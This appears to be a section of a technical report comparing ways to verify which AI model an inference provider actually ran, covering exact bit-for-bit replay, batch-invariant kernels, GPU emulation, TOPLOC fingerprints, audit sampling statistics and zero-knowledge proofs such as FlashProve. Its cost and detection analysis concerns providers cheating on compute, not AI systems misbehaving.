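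Other evidence is mixed. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service that relies on exact replay. They ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two H100 machines, and all 10,000 runs gave matching hashes. But in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input produced different tokens, and the paper doesn't identify the kernel responsible.

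Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, did find the cause in a similar case. On an H100, the default attention kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library gave different results for the same prompt, even when that prompt was the only request in the batch. At the 280th token, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to swap the top two tokens. The variation stopped when they disabled that kernel. Alves and colleagues traced another case to faulty memory and now require error-correcting memory. A verifier should therefore confirm that a set-up gives the same results on repeated runs before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

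### What the provider has to log

Cankaya lists five things that the verifier needs to know:

- the GPU model;
- the exact weights, in the format the provider serves;
- how the provider splits the model across GPUs, for prefill and decode separately;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at every forward pass.

The first four rarely change, so one record can cover many answers. Batch size can change with every token, but recording it adds only one integer per forward pass, shared by all requests in the batch. If the server mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, the log must also include each request's stage and length. To check the choice of tokens, the verifier also needs the seed and sampling settings.

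The verifier can usually fill the rest of the batch with dummy requests, because the other customers' text made no difference to the result in Cankaya's tests. But *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that some FP8 systems choose a single scaling factor for the whole batch, so one customer's text can affect another's numbers. Mixture-of-experts systems that limit how many tokens each expert accepts have the same problem. In both cases, exact replay would require the other customers' requests.

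The verifier can check the log by recomputing the inference, because a false entry will normally produce different bits. If the bits still match, the false entry made no difference to the computation. For example, Cankaya found that batch sizes of 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results.

Exact replay is slower than the replay that fingerprints use. Prefill and decode add numbers in different orders, so the verifier has to repeat the decode steps one at a time instead of using the faster prefill. To check one answer from a batch of 64, it also has to run a batch of 64, although it could check all 64 answers at once.

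The same mismatch makes it harder for a provider to pass off a small model's text as the claimed model's. If the provider runs the claimed model over the finished text in a prefill pass, the resulting bits will usually fail an exact check against decode. To pass, the provider would have to run the claimed model at decode speed or write a parallel kernel that adds numbers in the same order as decode.

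### Why an ordinary hash is then enough

Once honest runs produce exactly the same activations, SHA-256 works for activations too. The provider can send a 32-byte hash, and the verifier checks that its own hash matches. Cankaya suggests hashing the last hidden vector of the last token in a long text, because that vector depends on the tokens before it. For a 1,000-token answer, that one hash could replace about 8.5 KB of TOPLOC fingerprints.

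EigenAI already checks disputed outputs by recomputing them bit for bit. The provider signs a receipt that contains the GPU type and hashes of the request and output. The request fixes the software, driver version and random seed. If someone disputes an answer, a committee reruns the request and compares the bytes.

If the hashes differ, the verifier can't tell whether an honest provider logged one batch size wrongly or the provider served a different model. Sending a tolerant fingerprint alongside the hash would let the verifier distinguish these cases.

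### Imitating a GPU in software

A verifier may not own the provider's type of GPU, so Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary CPU and copies each rounding step. For example, an A100's tensor core adds eight products at a time to a running total and cuts off digits that fall outside a fixed window, and the emulator does the same. GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya recorded the hardware's output for every possible 32-bit input, and the emulator looks up the recorded values.

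In tests on Qwen3-4B, the emulator exactly matched the feed-forward blocks, which make up about half of each layer's steps, on an A100, L40, L40S and H100. It also matched all 71 million values compared in an attention block at 4,000 tokens, though the detailed results list this test only for the A100. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) independently built CPU simulators for tensor cores. These exactly reproduced 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, but the team hasn't extended them to attention or whole models.

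Proprietary kernels are a weak point. Cankaya's perfect scores are for CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source matrix library. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernels cuBLAS uses, so the emulator needs a catalogue of the kernel used for each matrix shape on each GPU. With that catalogue, it matched cuBLAS in nearly every test. The exception was a 100-token text on an H100, where cuBLAS used a kernel from the proprietary nvjet family and 37.9% of the values in one multiplication differed.

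Cankaya calls this an edge case because it disappeared at 250 tokens. It may matter more in decode, where the matrices have one row per request in the batch and so usually fewer than 250 rows.

The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. Cankaya inspected the routing code of one mixture-of-experts model and found only types of calculation that the emulator already supports, so extending the emulator looks feasible. Qwen3-30B-A3B and two other mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when run repeatedly on real GPUs with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

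Emulation is slow, but it could be practical for a verifier that checks only a small sample. Cankaya considers checking 3,200 texts a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server CPUs full time. Cankaya would allow at least 30 CPUs, because emulation could take ten or more times as much computation.

### Kernels that give the same result at any batch size

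A provider doesn't need to log batch size if it uses batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share the GPU. These kernels also close a small loophole in exact replay. With ordinary kernels, a provider could run a request at several batch sizes, pick the answer it prefers and truthfully log the batch size that produced it. This would work only where two tokens have nearly equal scores.

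People often quote a slowdown of about 20% for the kernels that Thinking Machines released in 2025. Cankaya describes this figure as lost throughput, while Cooper and colleagues describe it as the slowdown in matrix multiplication alone. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for a whole system using these kernels, compared with 34.35% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, another inference engine.

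*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, describes the overhead of the model's kernels as "minimal" but gives no percentage. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout. For attention, it wrote one kernel that handles a whole sequence on a single GPU core and another that splits the sequence across several cores, and made both add numbers in the same order. A company that designs its model and kernels together can do this more easily than a provider that serves many models.

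Judging by the newest figures, other providers can probably also get close to normal speed. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The results change because the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the values that control which kernel the engine uses, six for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives their measurements on four H100s alongside the older figures.

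| Kernels or system | What the figure covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | matrix multiplication | about 20% |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | whole system | 61.5% |
| SGLang deterministic mode, 2025 | whole system | 34.35% |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | its set of kernels | "minimal" |
| vLLM and SGLang deterministic modes, November 2026 | time per output token | 1.67 to 10.3 times normal |
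| Detent, November 2026 | time per output token | 1.04 to 1.17 times normal |

Some of the worst results for the deterministic modes come from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the system could answer them. At loads they could sustain, these modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases that Xin and colleagues report. Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic, and it took up to 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for a different kind.

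Another approach keeps the ordinary kernels and fixes the shape of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding. Qi and colleagues report that one version of BlockLock adds 0.5% to 0.8% to the running time in PyTorch. BlockLock's guarantee holds when the text or length of the other requests changes, but not when the number of requests changes.

Offering exact replay only to customers who ask for it may not save much compute. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for deterministic results forced its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper instead proposes generating tokens with the normal, faster kernels, checking them against a deterministic run and redoing any that differ.

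Batch-invariant kernels can also make prefill and decode agree. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers with each of three models, using fixed random seeds. Each answer was the same in different batches, and its token probabilities matched those from a later pass over the finished text. A verifier with such a system can use prefill, which is faster than decoding. A provider can also use prefill to fingerprint a small model's text, but the seed check now has no tolerance either, so a single token that differs from the claimed model's choice fails the answer. Token-DiFR, by contrast, has to average over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

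### Different GPUs

None of this makes an A100 produce the same results as an H100. Alves and colleagues found that none of their outputs matched between the two. Cankaya got identical results from two versions of the A100, and also from the H100 and its successor, the H200. The A100 and the A40 produced different results, although Nvidia sells both as the same generation.

Part of the difference comes from how the hardware's tensor cores add, which no software setting changes. Badash and colleagues give the example of 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001, with each term computed as a product on a tensor core. An A100 returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0.

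Cooper and colleagues avoid tensor cores. Their kernels use ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, whose results are defined down to the last bit by a published standard. In all seven test cases, the results were identical on an A100, L40S and H100. The kernels cover only the model's large matrix multiplications, and attention still uses the engine's own code. They run 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method that computes in fp32. That comparison doesn't measure how much slower they are than normal bf16 serving.

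Integers avoid the problem because adding them in a different order never changes the total, as long as the total fits in the available bits. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same SHA-256 hash for a small Qwen model on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor. But the provider would have to serve an integer version of the model, and customers would have to accept it as the model they paid for.

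If the verifier has neither matching hardware nor an emulator, it needs a tolerance again. Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 to see which changes would still be detectable. Switching between two 4-bit weight formats produced a difference 26.7 times as large as the hardware noise in prefill. Changing the batch size or the tensor-parallel set-up produced a difference about as large as the noise, so a verifier couldn't detect it.

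### When a tolerant fingerprint is still the practical choice

Tolerant fingerprints suit networks with many kinds of hardware. In SYNTHETIC-2, for example, an exact check would have required a complete log from each volunteer, plus a matching GPU or an emulator for every type of GPU the volunteers used.

Fingerprints also suit providers that want to keep their serving system private. The log needed for bit-for-bit recomputation shows what hardware a company uses, how it divides up its models and how busy it is. The verifier also needs any kernels the company has written itself. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes that each side rerun the work on machines it trusts, with rules on how they share the results. That may be worth the trouble for an agreement between governments, but hardly for a customer checking an ordinary API. With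 TOPLOC, the provider and verifier only have to agree on the weights and the exact tokens, and the verifier can replay the text by prefill on any suitable GPU it has.

Exact replay makes most sense when one organisation runs both the model and the check, such as a developer checking its own servers, because it already has the kernels, the logs and the right GPUs. Exact replay may also be worth using when a single altered answer could do serious damage, since checks that allow a tolerance are most vulnerable to that kind of attack.

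A provider could also send tolerant fingerprints with every answer and keep the log for disputes. If a customer found a prompt that made an honest run fail the tolerant check, the provider could hand over the log for that answer, and an exact replay would show that the run was honest.

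## What verification costs compared with zero-knowledge proofs

Producing a fingerprint takes the provider very little work. The verifier does most of the work, since it has to hold the model and run it again. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider does far more work than it took to generate the answer, but the customer can then check the result on an ordinary CPU without the weights.

### What a fingerprint costs

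In a test on Llama 2 13B, Ong and colleagues measured 0.26 milliseconds of extra work per token, or about a quarter of a second for a 1,000-token answer. A busy server that produces 2,000 tokens per second takes half a millisecond per token, so pausing to build the fingerprints would cut its speed by about a third. The INTELLECT-2 software avoided this slowdown by building them on the CPU.

The fingerprints take up about 8 bytes per token, roughly twice as much space as the text. Fingerprints for ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 85 GB.

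Since prefill is three to five times as fast as decode, replaying an answer takes 20% to 33% of the GPU time the provider used to generate it. The comparison adds almost no time. Ong and colleagues report the same validation time, 81 milliseconds, for TOPLOC and for a check on the raw activations. If the verifier checks one answer in 100, replay adds 0.2% to 0.33% to the GPU time used to generate answers.

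Keeping a model's weights loaded can cost more than running the model. Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, has 400 billion weights, which take up about 400 GB at one byte each. A verifier could run it on a machine with eight H100s, which have 80 GB each. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that machine costs about $11,500 a month, even if it is idle most of the time. A verifier that doesn't need quick results can collect answers and fingerprints, then rent the machine for an hour now and then to check them.

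### How many answers to check

Suppose a provider cheats on a fraction p of its answers and the verifier checks k answers at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an honest answer, so the chance of checking at least one dishonest answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 96%. The table gives the number of checks for two levels of confidence.

| Share of answers that are dishonest | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
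|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on traffic. The same 3,200 checks cover 0.32% of a million answers or 0.00032% of a billion, so auditing adds proportionally less work as a service grows.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a dishonest answer. If a check detects one with probability d, p becomes p × d, so a verifier whose checks catch half of the dishonest answers needs about twice as many samples. If a substitution always stays within the threshold, d is 0 and no number of checks will detect it unless the verifier also tracks averages.

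The false positive rate also affects how easily a verifier can detect rare cheating. In 3,200 checks, a provider that cheats on 0.1% of answers produces about three real alarms. Prime Intellect reported a false positive rate of about nine per million for SYNTHETIC-2. The verifier would expect 0.03 false alarms at that rate, so even one alarm would be strong evidence of cheating. But TOPLOC's original hardware test couldn't rule out a false positive rate of 0.25%, which would produce about eight false alarms and make three real ones hard to notice.

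### When cheating stops paying

Let s be what the provider saves on each dishonest answer, q the share of answers the verifier checks, and F the penalty for each one it catches. The expected penalty per dishonest answer is q × d × F, so cheating loses money on average when

q × d × F > s

If cheating saves $0.0005 per answer and the verifier checks one answer in 1,000 with perfect detection, the penalty has to exceed 50 cents to make cheating unprofitable. It has to exceed one dollar if the check catches only half of the dishonest answers it examines.

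Honest providers sometimes pay these penalties because the verifier wrongly rejects their answers. If it rejects a share f of honest answers and sets F at the lowest level that deters cheating, an honest provider's expected loss per answer is s × f / d. This loss is negligible at nine false positives per million, but at a 2% false positive rate it equals 2% of what the provider would have saved by cheating.

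A penalty works only if the verifier can collect it. A provider that can leave and come back under another name risks no more than its deposit and unpaid earnings. If it cheats on every answer, the verifier in this example will catch it after about 1,000 answers, when it has saved about 50 cents. But if the verifier checks answers only once a day and the provider serves 100,000 a day, the provider saves $50 before the check. The deposit has to cover whatever the provider can save during the delay.

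Many commercial providers have more at stake, because a single proven case of cheating could end a contract. If a provider serves ten million answers a month and faces 3,200 random checks, cheating on 0.1% of the answers saves it $5 and carries a 96% chance of getting caught. Cheating on 10% saves $500, but the provider would almost certainly be caught. Random audits are therefore a good defence against providers that cheat to cut costs.

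Random checks do little against someone who wants to alter one important answer. The chance that 3,200 checks include that answer is 0.032%, and a penalty based on the cost of computing would be tiny compared with the damage. To protect every answer, a verifier has to check each one, either by replaying the computation or with a zero-knowledge proof.

### What a zero-knowledge proof of inference does

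A zero-knowledge proof convinces the customer that an output follows from an input and a particular set of secret weights. Most recent systems produce a zkSNARK, a type of proof that is short, needs no conversation between the two sides and reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The process has five steps:

1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, because the equations in a proof have to hold exactly.
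2. It publishes a commitment to the converted weights.
3. It runs the model and records the intermediate results of the matrix multiplications, rounding steps and nonlinear functions.
4. It shows that these results satisfy the model's equations by testing the equations at random points. It derives the points from a hash of what it has already fixed, so it can't choose convenient ones.
5. The customer checks the proof against the input, the output and the commitment.

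The random test greatly reduces the customer's work. DeepProve (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding up the terms.

For example, suppose the provider claims that 3, 5, 8 and 14 add up to 30. Two binary digits, x and y, label each term. The formula g(x, y) = 3 + 2x + 5y + 4xy gives 3 at (0, 0), 5 at (1, 0), 8 at (0, 1) and 14 at (1, 1). All the arithmetic is modulo 101.

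- The provider adds the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a line, 11 + 8x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 11 and 19, add up to 30.
- The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and puts it into the line, which gives 91. The provider now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 91.
- The provider sends g(10, y) as another line, 23 + 45y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 68, which do add up to 91.
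- The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The second line gives 338, or 35 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(10, 7) once and also gets 35, so it accepts.

A provider that falsely claimed 31 would have to send a different first line. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so there is at most a 1 in 101 chance that the verifier's random number falls where they meet and the lie goes undetected. Otherwise, the provider has to defend another false statement in the next round. Real systems draw from far more than 101 numbers, which makes that chance much smaller.

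Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs a value that depends on the secret weights. The provider supplies that value and a proof that it matches the commitment. The verifier's work grows with the number of rounds, but the provider has to process every term, which is one reason proving takes so much more computation than checking.

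Functions such as exponentials don't reduce neatly to additions and multiplications. For these, Gailly and colleagues use lookup arguments, in which the provider shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. To keep the weights secret, a zero-knowledge system also masks the values it reveals with random numbers.

### How TOPLOC compared itself with zkLLM

The most widely quoted comparison of running times is badly out of date, and was misleading even when new. Ong and colleagues compared TOPLOC with *zkLLM* (2024), a system by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang. They reported that zkLLM took 986 seconds to generate a proof for Llama 2 13B and 803 seconds to validate it. They multiplied both figures by 2,000 tokens and concluded that one long answer would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check.

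The table in *zkLLM* labels these numbers differently. The 986 seconds is the time to commit to the weights, which the provider does once per model. Generating the proof takes 803 seconds, and checking it takes about 4 seconds. The proof covers a forward pass over 2,048 tokens. As in replay, one pass covers the whole text, so a provider could prove a finished 2,000-token text in about 13 minutes rather than 23 days.

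zkLLM's 803 seconds, spread over 2,048 tokens, is about 0.39 seconds per token, or roughly 1,500 times TOPLOC's 0.26 milliseconds. The figures in TOPLOC's comparison imply a ratio of 3.8 million. A full proof may take longer than 803 seconds, because Gailly and colleagues say that zkLLM covers only parts of the inference, such as the softmax step in attention.

### Proof systems in late 2026

FlashProve is much faster and was tested on a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic presented the open-source prototype on 2 November 2026 with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 with 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of ordinary memory processes about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads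 or 21 seconds on one.

Much of the speed comes from the model's structure. In each of Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, a token uses one of 128 experts, chosen by the router, and one expert that all tokens share. Only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are therefore used to compute each token. FlashProve records only the experts that ran, as 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. It also has to prove that the router picked the right ones, without revealing which they were. The system keeps the weights, about 232 GB, in ordinary memory and loads them onto the GPU in pieces, so one 80 GB card is enough.

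Batching also reduces the time per proof, because requests processed together share the part of the proof that checks the weights. One proof takes about 58 seconds, but 24 together take about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each. Larger batches are only slightly faster, with 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 and 123 for a batch of 64 (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). According to the software's own guide, batches of 64 are unreliable on 80 GB cards.

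Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. 孙 specifies that the provider's GPU time was 72 times what vLLM needed for the prefill stage of the same requests, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Serving a request also includes decode, which is slower. In a version of the test that checked every reply token, the reported speeds imply about 360 reply tokens per 1,024-token request. If decoding a token takes three to five times as long as prefilling it, the whole request takes 1.7 to 2.4 times as much GPU time as its prefill alone. The overhead is then closer to 30 to 55 times the GPU time of ordinary serving.

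VerInf, an open-source system, produced the only earlier proof for the same model. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine, and the proof was 93.6 GB. Checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores. FlashProve's faster hardware explains some of its advantage, but not why its proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

Gailly and colleagues' system proves every generated token for GPT-2, a small, early language model, and for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised its top speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026, reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks alpha results and accepts up to 16,000 tokens, far more than FlashProve's 1,024. Attestable has not released what others would need to rerun the test.

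| System | Model | Time or speed of proving | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 13B | 803 seconds per pass of 2,048 tokens | about 4 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 17.7 hours |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | not reported |
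| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens per second | 17 seconds |

The rows differ in hardware, model size and what the proof covers, so they are more useful for seeing how much progress has been made than for ranking the systems.

Proof systems also differ in the mathematics they rely on. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, and its proofs grow only with the logarithm of the computation's size. It relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, but a large quantum computer could compute them. FlashProve uses hash functions instead, and Razzaq reports that Anthropic expects it to withstand such computers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) keeps its proofs the same size for any computation by having the provider prove that it has checked other proofs. It applies this method to a converted version of a DeepSeek model.

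### One request checked both ways

FlashProve's baseline is a prefill pass over the same requests, which is what a TOPLOC verifier runs, so its timings show how much GPU time a fingerprint check would take. For a 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick, dividing 9.3 seconds by 72 and by 94 gives 0.13 and 0.10 GPU-seconds.

The TOPLOC column assumes that the model generated all 1,024 tokens, so the fingerprint for the prompt isn't counted, and that TOPLOC's time per token is the same as for Llama 2 13B.

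| | TOPLOC | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra work | 0.27 seconds, alongside generation | 9.3 GPU-seconds in a batch of 24, or 58 alone |
| Data for this request | 8,256 bytes | 18.78 MB |
| Verifier's work | 0.10 to 0.13 GPU-seconds | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 on one |
| What the verifier has to hold | the weights, about 400 GB in FP8 | a 6.5 MB download |
| One-time preparation | none | 39 minutes for about 16 million requests |

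The proof is about 2,300 times the size of the fingerprints. At $2 per GPU-hour, generating the proof costs about half a cent, or $5 per million tokens. The replay costs about 7 cents per million tokens.

If a CPU thread costs 4 cents an hour, checking the proof for 21 seconds on one thread costs about three times as much as the replay on a fully used GPU. But the customer doesn't need the GPUs or the weights, and that saving matters most to someone who wants to check only a few answers.

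A verifier could also ask for proofs of only a random sample. Producing 3,200 proofs would take about 8.3 hours on one H100, compared with 5 to 7 minutes of GPU time to replay the same answers. At the assumed price, that is about $17 compared with 20 cents, so even proofs are affordable for audits of this size. Checking the proofs one at a time on 24 threads would take 15 hours. Checking 24 at once, one per thread, would take about 47 minutes if the machine has enough memory.

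The proofs for this sample would take up about 60 GB. TOPLOC can require more data, because the provider has to send a fingerprint with every answer before the verifier picks its sample. For ten million answers of this length, the fingerprints would take up about 83 GB.

FlashProve doesn't need an early fingerprint, as long as the proof covers every reply token and the customer has kept the reply. The provider always picks the highest-scoring token, so the input and the committed weights determine the whole reply. If a cheaper model produced a different reply, the provider can't create a valid proof for it afterwards, even with the genuine weights.

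### What the extra cost buys

A proof that covers every token of a reply shows that the claimed model would have chosen each one, which a TOPLOC fingerprint can't show. But most of FlashProve's published figures come from proofs that check only the first token of the reply. 孙 reports that checking every token added no measurable time, so there seems to be little reason to check fewer.

A proof also has no tolerance for noise. An FP8 cache, a light fine-tune or a carefully hidden change to one activation would break the equations if it changed any recorded value. FlashProve aims for 128-bit security, so forging a proof should take around 2¹²⁸ steps. Exact replay has no tolerance for noise either, but the verifier still needs the weights and matching hardware.

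The guarantee depends on the software being correct. Pogorelec points out that FlashProve has three versions: the one in the paper, one in the proof-checking language Lean, and the code that runs. Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. The Lean version includes a slow verifier, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. That is reassuring about ordinary proofs, but an attacker would look for an unusual proof on which the two verifiers disagree.

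Anyone with the commitment can check a proof, including customers of closed models and customers without GPUs. FlashProve hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the model's architecture. The customer still needs a reason to believe the committed weights belong to the model they paid for. With a closed model, the proof shows that the same weights produced every output, but the customer has to trust the developer about which model those weights belong to.

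Some uses could justify the price. 孙 describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a company proves that a model spent at least a million tokens examining a software patch and found no flaw. In the test that checked every reply token, FlashProve reached 39 reply tokens per second. At that rate, a million tokens would take about seven hours on one H100. This is a small expense for important software, though the work would have to fit into pieces of 1,024 tokens.

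### The model has to change its arithmetic

A TOPLOC provider can keep its usual number format and kernels, but FlashProve's proof covers a whole-number version of Maverick that Anthropic's team made from public 4-bit weights. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists this among the prototype's restrictions, along with the short context and the requirement to always choose the top-scoring token. Song's keyed sampling rule would remove the token requirement.

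If the provider answers with an ordinary FP8 model and proves the integer version later, the two models will sometimes pick different tokens. Even if they agreed on 99% of tokens, only about 3% of 360-token replies would match in full, assuming the mismatches are independent, so the provider could not prove most of its honest replies.

Ong and colleagues list zkLLM as rejecting 100% of honest runs when the computation is non-deterministic. That would be consistent with a provider running the model in floating point for customers but in integers for the proof. The provider can avoid these rejections by serving the integer model from the start, but customers then get a slightly different model.

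The provider can avoid making customers wait by sending the answer first and proving it later on separate machines. The customer may then read or act on a tampered answer before the missing proof reveals the tampering. Replay is quicker than proving, but an auditor that checks stored answers once a day takes longer to detect tampering.

### Using privacy to make checking cheaper

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes a middle option between fingerprints and full proofs, using privacy methods that hide the customer's request from the provider to help verify the computation. A provider that can't read a request has trouble telling whether it is a test or preparing a false result to suit it.

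The paper describes two protocols with different levels of protection. One, logit fingerprinting with noise, runs on SIGMA, a system for secure multi-party computation. In this kind of computation, several machines work on scrambled pieces of the data, and none has access to the whole. For one forward pass of Llama 2 7B, the protocol was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method at the time.

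The paper describes its guarantees as weaker than those of zero-knowledge proofs, but it reports that the protocols are robust to many kinds of attack. Multi-party computation also generally relies on the machines not combining the data they each hold, which is hard to ensure when one company runs them all. The 15-fold advantage dates from February 2026, nine months before FlashProve, so it may have shrunk or disappeared. The privacy would still be useful, because FlashProve hides the provider's weights from the customer but not the customer's prompt from the provider.
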